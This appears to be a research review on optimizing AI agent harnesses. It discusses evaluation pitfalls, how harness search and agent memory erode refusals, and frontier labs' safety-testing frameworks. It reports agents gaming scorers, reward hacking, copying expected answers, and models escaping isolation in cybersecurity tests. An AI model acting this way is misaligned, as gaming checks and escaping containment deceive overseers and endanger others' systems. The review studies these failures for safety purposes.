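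There were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode on the larger set, probably because OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard bugs, in both runs. Testing only Qwen would have led to the opposite conclusion about OpenCode from testing only DeepSeek.

Liu and Han also calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Vats and Golev ran each combination once on 50 tasks, so their result is compatible with anything from no difference to one of more than ten points. The direction of the cost finding is more certain than its size. When Liu and Han priced each kind of token at the vendor's rates, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model and less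 than 10% more with another.

### Luck, shortcuts and extra attempts

These studies compared finished harnesses. An automatic search adds a further problem, because it tries many versions and reports the winner. Suppose a search tests 20 harnesses on 50 tasks, and every one of them has a true success rate of 50%. The standard deviation of each measured score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{50}}\approx 7.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

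If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate. The winner appears to solve about 63% of tasks, a gain of 13 points from luck alone. It would fall back to 50% on fresh tasks. With 500 tasks, the false gain would be about 4 points.

In practice some candidates really are better than others. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, extend the calculation to that case. Let s be the true spread among the candidates, e the measurement noise, and κ the number of standard deviations by which the best of K draws exceeds the average (1.87 for 20). The winner's score then overstates its true quality by an average of

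$$\kappa\,\frac{e^{2}}{\sqrt{s^{2}+e^{2}}}$$

If the candidates differ by as much as the noise, with s and e both 7.1 points, the winner will look about 19 points better than the average candidate, and about half of that lead will be real. This version of the formula assumes normally distributed errors and a set of tasks that the search has not already used.

Most searches reuse their tasks, which can inflate their scores. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, kept whatever scored higher, and checked the results on 600 questions not used in the search. The search's final score was 13 to 20 points too high when it used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the proposed changes were improvements, and most did harm. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not produce better instructions over whole runs.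 A remedy that takes less computation is to score the first and last versions on 64 untouched questions. This removes the bias on average, but a single estimate is still off by about six points.

Testing a harness on new questions doesn't correct for a flaw they share with the questions used to develop it. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option stated that another answer was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and that option was right every time. All three search methods found this pattern. On new questions, one of the resulting harnesses was right on all 53 that contained such an option and on only 22 of the 71 that did not.

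In a simulation of household chores, a search for a harness to run a model with 0.8 billion weights produced a 503-line program that listed where 47 kinds of object are usually found. The program completed every search task without calling the model.

Ding and colleagues analyzed the gains in 21 cases where a search had clearly raised the score on its own tasks. They disabled the shortcuts they could find and gave the original harness as much computation as the new one used. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, so at most the remaining third could be a general improvement. The results were better for fixing software bugs, where one search raised Qwen3-30B's score by 33 points and only 6% of that gain came from extra computation or detectable shortcuts. But for two other models on the same benchmark, the new harness did worse than the old one on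 fresh bugs, even though the researchers had found no shortcut in it.

Leaked answers can also inflate scores. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their test environments still contained the project's later history, including the official fix. After they deleted that history, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points. In Liu and Han's early runs, which allowed web access, 71% of attempts by the Qwen and DeepSeek models fetched the fix from GitHub. Better search tools in the harness would have raised scores in those runs without improving the programming.

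*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether searching for a better harness improves results more than retrying the task. Each method got the equivalent of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the command-line benchmark used to test Meta-Harness. Without access to the tests, three models averaged 68.2% in the original harness and 67.4% in the one found by the search. Having the model make five attempts and pick the best gave 72.3%. With access to the tests, and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts passed, the new harness reached 79.0% and the original reached 82.0%.

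With access to the tests, the searched harness was only 2 points better than the original on a single attempt. An improved harness can be reused, whereas making five attempts costs five times as much every time, but in this case there was little improvement to reuse.

### An audit of one search

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a search that seemed to have passed the usual check, using a small Qwen model tuned on the biology of aging. The starting harness let the model reason within a tight token limit. The search found a "rescue" in which the harness called the model again if it had used nearly all its tokens, this time with an instruction not to reason first. Accuracy rose, and it also rose on a second set of questions.

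The audit turned up three problems:

- **An unreadable baseline.** In a corrected rerun of 556 questions, the scoring program could not extract a single answer from the starting harness. The rescue's gain came from answers that had become readable, which is no evidence that the model was answering better.
- **An untried alternative.** Turning off the model's reasoning from the start did about as well as the rescue for less than half the tokens. The search had never tried this setting.
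- **Leaked answers.** The program that called the model had been inserting the correct answer to each question into the conversation, as if the model had already given it.

The second set of questions could not have exposed the leak, because every call had the same defect. Xu and Chen later planted known defects in a similar test system, one at a time. In 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, repeating the experiment reproduced the false result.

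The study also ran GEPA, the prompt optimizer, on the larger Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on the aging questions rose from 20% to about 54%, but always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have scored 53.9%. With the optimized prompt, the model answered "Yes" to questions about mortality at least 94% of the time, up from 16%.

This evidence covers small models and mostly multiple-choice questions, and it does not show that such gains are usually false. GEPA's harnesses clearly beat a constant answer on one of three further benchmarks. Still, three easy checks exposed the problems: reading the raw inputs, counting the answers the scorer could not parse, and comparing the result with the simplest alternative.

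### Big Sleep

All these shortcuts are possible because a benchmark has a known answer. Finding a flaw that nobody knew about is harder to fake. In autumn 2024, Google's Big Sleep, which uses a code browser and debugger, found a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database engine built into many phones and browsers. The developers fixed it before it reached an official release. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about, and the next month it reported 20 more flaws in various open-source programs.

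The debugger matters because it lets the model run the program on an input that it thinks will cause a crash and see what happens, so it can easily discard wrong guesses and prove right ones. Measuring how much the tools contributed to the discoveries, though, would require testing the same model on the same code without them. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024, and general coding agents now do related work, such as finding and repairing the planted flaws in CWE-bench.

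### How large the effect is, by task

For fixing reported bugs with a strong model, a more elaborate harness now adds a few points at most. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenCode with the simpler mini-SWE-agent on 300 such bugs. OpenCode led by 6 points with an older Qwen model, under 3 points with the newest Qwen model, and less than 1 point with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, against 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three fuller harnesses with mini-SWE-agent on 58 series of coding requests, using four models. None of the three improved any model's results, and in five of the twelve comparisons the fuller harness did clearly worse.

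The harness matters more when the work is long and open-ended. Hu and colleagues also had models write whole programs from scratch, which can take tens of thousands of lines. The two strongest models scored 7 to 9 points higher with OpenCode and Claude Code than with mini-SWE-agent, while weaker models did not benefit consistently. When the researchers added one component at a time, specialized helper agents raised scores by 4 to 6 points and better file tools by about 4. Compressing the history of the run lowered them by 4 to 5, probably because the model lost requirements it still needed. Every model ran with its reasoning switched off, so these figures may not hold for models as people normally use them. But in *MemoHarness* (2026), automatic search also produced larger gains on long tasks than on short coding problems that models already handle well.

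The largest gains over a fair baseline come from unfamiliar games. Wang and colleagues let a model revise its harness for each game it was playing, and compared this with repeated attempts in a fixed harness on the same budget. In relative terms, scores were 80% higher on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out, and 11% higher on another set. The games give feedback throughout and leave a lot of room for improvement, while on Terminal-Bench the original harness already passed about two thirds of the tasks.

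## What happens to safety-tuned behavior when the harness is optimized

A search that improves a system's coding can also change how often it refuses harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, saw this with AFlow, an optimizer that rewrites the sequence of model calls in a program. AFlow started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and spent 20 rounds revising the program to solve more exercises from HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark. The researchers then sent requests for harmful code to the original program and the best revision. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

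The new program generated three answers separately and then combined them into one. On harmful requests, the combining step could favor a more detailed and more dangerous answer, even though the design looked harmless. In one case, it chose a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over one that only simulated an attack by printing messages.

If the model refuses each attempt independently with probability q, and the program refuses only when all three attempts do, then the program refuses with probability q³. For q = 0.363 that is 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. The match is probably partly luck, because models refuse some requests nearly every time and others almost never. But retries give the model more chances to produce a harmful answer, just as they give it more chances to produce a correct one. Adding an instruction to pay attention to safety when combining the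 answers raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

### Why refusals may not carry over

Safety tuning makes a model more likely to refuse inputs that resemble the ones it was trained to refuse. An optimized harness can place the same request in a very different input, for example after pages of saved strategies.

The harness also divides the work differently. For example, it may have the model pick the best of three answers rather than decide whether to answer at all.

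Harness optimization also changes the definition of success. During safety tuning, the developer rewards the model for refusing harmful requests. If a capability benchmark contains no harmful requests, a change that removes refusals doesn't affect the score, so the search can keep it.

These are reasons to expect safety-tuned behavior to change, but not necessarily to get worse. A new prompt could also make a model more cautious.

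When a search produces a harmful system, the remedy depends on the cause. In the AFlow experiment, the score measured something the researchers wanted, and the search delivered it, but also produced a harm that the score didn't measure. Adding safety to the score might have helped. In other cases, the system games the scorer, so the score rises without any improvement in what it is supposed to measure. Adding safety to the score may then only create another number to inflate. Someone may also deliberately misuse the search by choosing a score that rewards harm.

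### Harm that the score ignores

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) was an early demonstration, in which a language model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement. "In-context" means that the optimization happens through the text the model reads, with no change to its weights. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) report in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that engagement rose in this experiment but the tweets also became more toxic. The audience was simulated, so the result shows what such a loop can do but not how real readers would respond.

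Later studies looked at agents that save what they learn. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether experience from harmless tasks alone can make an agent less safe. Their agents completed ordinary web and household tasks and stored short lessons from them. On new tasks, the agents looked up the three most relevant lessons at each step. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks and measured how often they acted unsafely, before and after adding the lessons. They tested seven models on three benchmarks, with these results for the four largest or best-known:

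| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |

Some of these changes are small enough to be noise, but the rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The average increases were about 12, 3 and 8 points. When the agents kept adding lessons as they worked, the rate rose early and no model returned to its original level.

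Long prompts can confuse a model by themselves, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then acted unsafely on 38% of the BrowserART tasks, close to its original 37%, compared with 51% when it had lessons it had gathered as it worked. The content of the lessons therefore caused the increase. The researchers think this happened because lessons from successful tasks describe how to get things done, but not when to stop.

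They also examined cases in which a safe response had become unsafe. Many involved a routine sequence of steps, or an action such as lighting a flame that is safe in one setting and dangerous in another. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so that it could finish a harmful task it had previously failed. Some agents had looked safe only because they were failing, so part of the measured decline in safety is a gain in ability. More refusal training might not have changed the original scores on such tasks at all.

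When GPT-4o's memory also included refusals of harmful tasks, unsafe behavior rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks.

Shao, Ren and colleagues found the largest drop in refusals. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix software bugs for three rounds and summarize the strategies that worked. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so fewer than half of the requests it no longer refused led to successful attacks. Adding a note that told the model to treat these memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9%. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may be affected more or less.

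Agents can also reuse their own tools unsafely. The same researchers gave eight models pairs of similar tasks, the second of which required more attention to security. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely, either because the tool they had saved was flawed or because they skipped a necessary check when using it. One agent wrote a tool that removed items such as names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Because 65.5% is the overall rate of unsafe handling, it doesn't show how much worse reuse is than writing a new tool each time.

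*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, explains such failures as a change in what stored information may be used for. For example, permission to store a document does not imply permission to follow it as an instruction. The survey also finds little evidence on how to repair these failures. Blocking one bad action leaves the memory that led to it in place, and few studies test whether a correction also fixes the rules and tools that the agent derived from that memory.

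### Gaming the scorer

Memory can also lead an agent to game its own feedback. Shao, Ren and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its customer ratings. Its behavior was stable for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

In a separate test, the researchers wrote 40 sets of memories by hand, in which some simple action had usually earned good feedback. Seven leading models repeated the action against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. In one medical case, an agent whose memories showed good feedback for reassuring people told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Because the researchers designed the memories to be misleading, the 71.8% measures how easily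 the models can be misled, not how often this would happen in practice.

A language model used as the scorer can also inflate its grades. Pan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays for five rounds, using grades and suggestions from a second copy. Human graders scored every draft by the same criteria. The model's grades rose well above the human grades, which stalled and then fell in the last round. A copy that graded each draft without seeing the earlier conversation stayed close to the human grades. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the grader saw different amounts of the history. These results suggest that the shared conversation, more than the use of a model as grader, caused the inflation.

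The essay loop carries nothing over to the next task, so it is not an outer loop, but an outer loop with a similar grader could have the same problem. Better models may not solve it. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, but *COBALT* (2026) reports that even the latest models it tested often changed correct code to satisfy incorrect tests.

Zhang and colleagues used their self-rewriting system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, to look for ways to reduce hallucination, a safety problem in which a model makes things up. One agent gamed the test by scoring high without solving the problem, and gaming was more common when the researchers did not hide the functions that checked for hallucination. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior in the agents, but warned that a self-rewriting loop could amplify misalignment over generations if its benchmark leaves out safety.

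*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early test runs in which agents opened saved results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answer. The developers noticed because these runs passed a test case that no agent could pass without cheating. Deliberately including such a case would be an easy way to detect this kind of cheating.

Security scores can be gamed too. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a search for harnesses that write secure code. The original harness had scored 46.7 out of 100, but reward hacking produced a perfect score on 30 tasks, with every program appearing to work and every attack appearing to fail. To prevent this, the system now restores the scoring files after every edit and tests the result on tasks withheld from the proposer. Scores on withheld tasks are much better evidence than the perfect score, and the final harness scored 86.7 on one such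 set and 66.7 on another.

Gaming matters more in an outer loop than in a single task because later versions inherit the modified harness, as *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out. More optimization can also make gaming more common. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) examined agents that repeatedly revised a program to improve its measured performance. The share of cases with gains on the measure but not on the real task rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These agents were optimizing ordinary code, though, not their own harnesses.

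*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that such failures follow from optimizing imperfect measures with capable models, whatever the details of training. But gaming does not always increase as a harness evolves. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested successive agents from a self-rewriting system on writing code for graphics chips, a kind of task not used to select them. Later agents gamed these tasks less than earlier ones, although the selection score had never measured gaming. The experiment does not identify which changes were responsible, so it is unclear whether other searches would have the same benefit.

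### Putting safety into the score

Suppose one harness solves 60% of its tasks and handles 95% of sensitive requests properly, while another solves 62% and handles 60% properly. A search that optimizes only accuracy picks the second. If the score is accuracy plus safety, the first wins by 1.55 to 1.22. The second wins only if safety has less than about 0.06 times the weight of accuracy, so even a modest weight on safety can change the result.

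Mukherjee and Tanjim used a score of this kind in MoMHa, which searches over whole harness programs:

$$R=\text{accuracy}+\lambda_s\,\text{safety}-\lambda_t\,\text{tokens}$$

They set λₛ to 1 and chose λₜ so that 1,000 extra tokens lowered the combined score as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy. The proposer received the full traces and all three measurements for each example, and the combined score determined which harness to keep.

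The safety tests use requests that are fine for most people but risky for a particular user. For example, an assistant should refuse to buy tequila for a user who has disclosed that they have hepatitis, but should buy it for an ordinary customer. The score is the average of the refusal rate on risky requests and the help rate on harmless ones, so a harness that refuses either everything or nothing scores 0.5.

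The MoMHa harnesses scored 0.781, compared with 0.747 for the best prompt optimizer and 0.569 for a version of Meta-Harness that optimized only accuracy. The successful strategy was to classify the user's situation before deciding how to respond. A second judge model's ratings matched most of the original judge's.

The gap between 0.569 and 0.781 shows how much a search can gain when it takes safety into account. It doesn't show whether searching for accuracy makes a harness less safe because, according to an appendix, the accuracy-only method did no searching on the safety tasks and used a prepared baseline harness. The AFlow experiment is better evidence on that question, since it compares the same system before and after optimization.

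Mukherjee and Tanjim also changed one part of MoMHa at a time. The capability column gives average accuracy on seven kinds of task, and the last column gives average tokens per example.

| Version | Capability | Safety | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MoMHa | 0.539 | 0.781 | 572 |
| Accuracy first, then tokens | 0.520 | 0.735 | 667 |
| No written safety guidance | 0.528 | 0.716 | 620 |
| No penalty for tokens | 0.512 | 0.748 | 641 |
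| Combined scores instead of traces | 0.539 | 0.754 | 640 |

Removing the proposer's written safety guidance lowered safety the most. Searching for accuracy first did worse on all three measures, apparently because it settled on an expensive design that the later search for savings could only trim. But removing the token penalty also lowered safety, for no obvious reason, so differences of a few points may come from luck in the search. In another experiment, removing the guidance and suggested strategies for one safety task raised the combined evaluation score by 20%.

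The full method also used 21% more tokens on average than the accuracy-only harnesses. Its accuracy was higher on coding (58% against 25%), but 12 points lower on both multiple-choice questions and finding names in text. Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute the loss on names to the token penalty. That explanation does not fit the multiple-choice questions, where the accuracy-only harness was more accurate (69.8% against 57.8%) and also used fewer tokens (359 against 783). These figures are averages over 12 models, but the search used only one, so a harness that suited that model may have suited the others less well.

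*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search aimed at security cut the success rate of harmful user requests from 50.9% to 12.6%, and that of attacks hidden in outside content from 40.4% to 7.4%. Performance on ordinary tasks fell by 3.3 points.

### Deliberate misuse

These safety gains depend on the person running the search wanting a safe system. Mukherjee and Tanjim acknowledge that someone could use their framework to look for harmful harnesses, and that its restrictions on generated code would not stop a person who runs that code elsewhere. Better scoring would not prevent this misuse, because the person seeking harm also chooses how harnesses are scored. Dividing work among several models can also weaken safeguards that each model has on its own.

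## What safety tests of a model cover, and when they are repeated

Before releasing a powerful new model, the largest AI companies test whether it could help someone cause severe harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They can only test it in their own harnesses, so the results may go out of date when someone builds a better harness, even if the model stays the same.

### The parts of a capability test

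A test begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company replaced in 2026, calls for evaluators to identify the actor, the route of attack, the abilities the model would need, and the kind of harm. If the actor is a small criminal group that can use existing hacking tools but cannot find new flaws in well-protected software, the test should measure how well the model finds such flaws.

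The evaluators next need tasks. They cannot attack a real power grid, so they might collect 100 programs, each with a flaw that the model has not seen before. They choose a harness, perhaps with a command line, a code browser and a debugger, and limit the tokens, time and attempts for each program. The score is the share of programs in which the model finds the flaw.

The evaluators then compare the score with a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides cyber risk into three tiers. One way for a model to reach the top tier is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, using tools but no human help. This criterion covers a model together with its tools, so meeting it depends on C as well as W. No benchmark measures this ability directly, so OpenAI uses scores on simpler tests as a warning sign. A low score can help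 rule out the top tier. A high score leads to further work, such as having experts try to misuse the model.

The number of attempts a test allows can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. In the CWE-bench results described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 67.1% of attempts but solved 79.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts, so it would cross a 75% threshold only if the rules allowed retries.

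The harness matters in the same way. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which one model was asked to make the same video game in two harnesses. In the simple harness, it took 20 minutes, cost $9 and produced a broken game. In the fuller one, it took six hours, cost $200 and produced a working game. An evaluator who tried only the simple harness might have concluded that the model could not build the game. They also cite a mobile app development test on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored six times as high in one harness as in another, but this is weaker evidence than the ratio suggests, because the model solved only six of 50 tasks in one harness and one in the other.

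### Why the result is a lower bound

Let s(W, C, b) be the expected score of a model with weights W in harness C on budget b. The evaluators measure it with their own harness C₀ and budget b₀. An attacker can choose any harness from a set H and spend up to B. If C₀ is in H and b₀ is no more than B, the attacker could simply copy the test setup, so

$$s(W,C_0,b_0)\;\le\;\max_{C\in H,\;b\le B}\; s(W,C,b)$$

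OpenAI treats a one-time attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving.

A measured score can still overstate what a particular attacker could do with the model. The model may have scored well by luck or by finding a shortcut in the tasks, or the evaluators may have an advantage that the attacker lacks. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy called for testing models without their safety training, on the assumption that attackers might get around the safeguards or steal the weights. Someone using the ordinary product might be able to do less than those tests suggest.

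The inequality also applies only to what a model can do, not to what it tends to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped isolation during cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and other organizations' systems. Gertler and colleagues recount that OpenAI later built an evaluation of how often models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the production harness and its system prompt could cut this tendency by more than 100-fold compared with the research setup. The figure comes from a single evaluation, but it shows that testing a model only in the production harness could make it look far safer than it is in other setups.

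### The safety margin

Evaluators can allow for the unknown gap with a safety margin. Let T be the threshold, ŝ the measured score, e its standard error and g the gain they expect from better harnesses before the next test. A cautious rule would treat the model as having crossed the threshold if

$$\hat{s}+g+1.64\,e\;\ge\;T$$

The last term on the left allows, with 95% confidence, for the model scoring low by chance. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model finds the flaws in 48 of 100 programs. The standard error is about 5 points, which makes the last term 8.2. If the evaluators expect a gain of 5 points, the total is 48 + 5 + 8.2 = 61.2, and they should act as if the model had crossed the threshold. With 400 programs and the same 48% score, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the total 57.1, below the threshold. A larger test can therefore help a developer avoid unnecessary restrictions.

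The companies rely more on judgment than on a formula like this. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models at this level during development, whether or not the company plans to release them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, although it had not shown that Astra had the capability.

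Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next assessment. Google also tries to give the models it tests suitable scaffolding and computation, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build.

### When the companies test again

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues recognize that companies already test models in good harnesses, but they criticize the timing of the tests. They argue that new assessments mostly follow events in training, such as the end of a training run, so a harness rewritten between assessments goes unexamined. That gap could be serious if, as they suppose, a new harness can extend what a frozen model can do.

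The companies' own texts support this criticism only in part:

| Framework | Events that can prompt a new assessment | Regular schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | First outside release; a later version with materially greater capabilities | No fixed interval |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | Further training; use in OpenAI's own systems that materially increases risk; a serious incident | Decision every six months on whether to update the model's report |
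| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Public release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model with significantly greater risks | Risk report every three to six months |

The criticism applies best to Google's framework. The company checks for a material change in capability when it completes a further training run on a model. It may test more often if the general rate of progress makes its safety buffer too small, but it does not mention new harnesses as a reason to do so. Yet Google expects any acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone." It gives this as a reason not to require the most burdensome security for the weights of such models.

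The criticism is wrong about Anthropic's current policy. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say it requires a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute," a measure of training progress, or after six months of improvements made after the initial training. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this rule appears only in the change log, under October 2024. The 2025 version still included the rule, but it wasn't limited to training. The six months covered "finetuning and other capability elicitation methods," and a footnote gave better prompts and agent scaffolding as examples. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure how much these methods added to the model's capabilities.

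Anthropic now publishes risk reports on a schedule, whether or not it has trained anything new. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models, so the company could detect a gain from a new harness within about six months. But the policy does not require Anthropic to repeat each model's tests in the best harness then available, so it could rely on old results and miss the gain.

Under OpenAI's framework, a change to the harness triggers a new risk assessment only if it connects a model to the company's own systems and materially increases the model's risk. OpenAI will then also update the model's report. This commitment applies to models covered by the European Union's AI Act. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also note that the older *Preparedness Framework* covers any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including major agents used only inside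 the company.

OpenAI's only rule for other people's harnesses is that it may, but need not, run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. It can also skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, but it may be unable to tell without testing the model in newer harnesses. OpenAI (2026) says that this framework explains how it meets new legal requirements, and that the *Preparedness Framework* is still its basis for managing the most serious risks.

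The company changed its practices further after the July incident and the warning about Astra. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and announced stronger isolation for code that models write, as Constellation Research reported. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers its original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described a new requirement that a model be reviewed before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. This moves scrutiny earlier in development, but reviews are still tied to the model's progress and not to changes made to harnesses after release.

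A narrower version of the criticism therefore holds, which is that none of the three companies commits to retesting a model when someone else builds a better harness for it.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

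$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_W(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Suppose a model predicts a four-token text one token at a time, and gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, meaning it was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. That seems plausible, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

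The formula suggests a further problem, which is inferred here from the definition and not taken from either company. Perplexity depends only on the weights and the text, so a frozen model's perplexity on a fixed text stays the same however much its harness improves. Luo and colleagues raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by nearly 19 points by putting it in a loop that ran its code, but this cannot have changed its perplexity on any fixed text. A harness could lower perplexity by showing the model related documents first, but that would change the text the model reads, and a sensible standard would forbid it.

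Companies could use perplexity to compare progress in training without arguing over whose harness is fair, and measuring it takes little compute. A limit on perplexity might slow the growth in what models contribute to a system, but it could not be used to tell when a particular system had become dangerous.

### Making the original test stronger

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers estimate what an actor with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than look for the model's absolute ceiling. For the criminal group in the example, evaluators might allow $20,000 and a month of work. Part of the money could pay for an automatic harness search. GPT-6 Astra cost $3.87 per attempt on CWE-bench, so trying each of 60 harnesses once on 50 similar tasks would cost about $11,600, which a frontier developer can easily afford.

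Such a search would catch gains that known methods can already produce, and the kind of mismatch that made Qwen3.8-27B look incapable in Goose. As with any search, the evaluators would need to compute the final score on tasks that the search didn't use.

The larger drawback is the security risk. A model without safety training, in a harness tuned to find software flaws, is itself dangerous, and the July incident showed how hard it can be to contain such tests. The evaluators would also have to guard the best-performing harness, which may be a small program that anyone could copy.

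Even well-funded evaluators are unlikely to match the best result from many outside groups. If 1,000 groups each spent the evaluators' budget, and their harnesses' scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would score about 10 points above the average. Google acknowledges that others may put far more effort into bringing out a model's capabilities than its own evaluators do. Goemans and colleagues recommend working with outside testers and national security agencies, who can build specialized harnesses and use restricted data, but acknowledge that developers may not be able to anticipate everything.

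### Testing again and planning ahead

Goemans and colleagues also propose that developers monitor agent leaderboards, research papers, code repositories and social media, and reassess their released models when a new technique appears. This monitoring would catch a published method such as Meta-Harness, but not one that a criminal group or a government kept secret.

Repeating the full assessment after every published gain would also produce many false alarms, because these gains often come from luck, shortcuts or a poor starting harness. A developer should first check whether the new method helps on a few relevant tasks. Full assessments take a lot of staff time. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its assessments from three months to six because frequent testing was taking time away from more thorough tests and better methods. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat only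 the tests on which a model came closest to a threshold.

A forecast can allow for private harnesses as well as public ones because it adds the expected gain, g, before anyone demonstrates it, but g is hard to choose. Goemans and colleagues think forecasts are most promising for extra computation at answer time, where researchers have found regular trends, and less promising for new scaffolds. Measured gains from a better harness have ranged from almost nothing to about 50 points. Anthropic's first policy set a fixed buffer of a sixfold difference in effective compute, but the company dropped the buffer in 2024 because it did not think the science could support a precise number.

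A margin can also be too large, which might lead the developer to withhold a harmless model or restrict legitimate security work. In the earlier example, raising g from 5 to 15 points would mean treating any model that scored above about 37% as if it had reached 60%.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues object that no fixed margin is enough, because a harness may keep extending what a model can do until the next assessment. That is a good reason not to rely on a margin for years. More frequent tests would reduce the gain that each margin has to cover, so margins and frequent tests work better together.

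### Tracking changes to the harness

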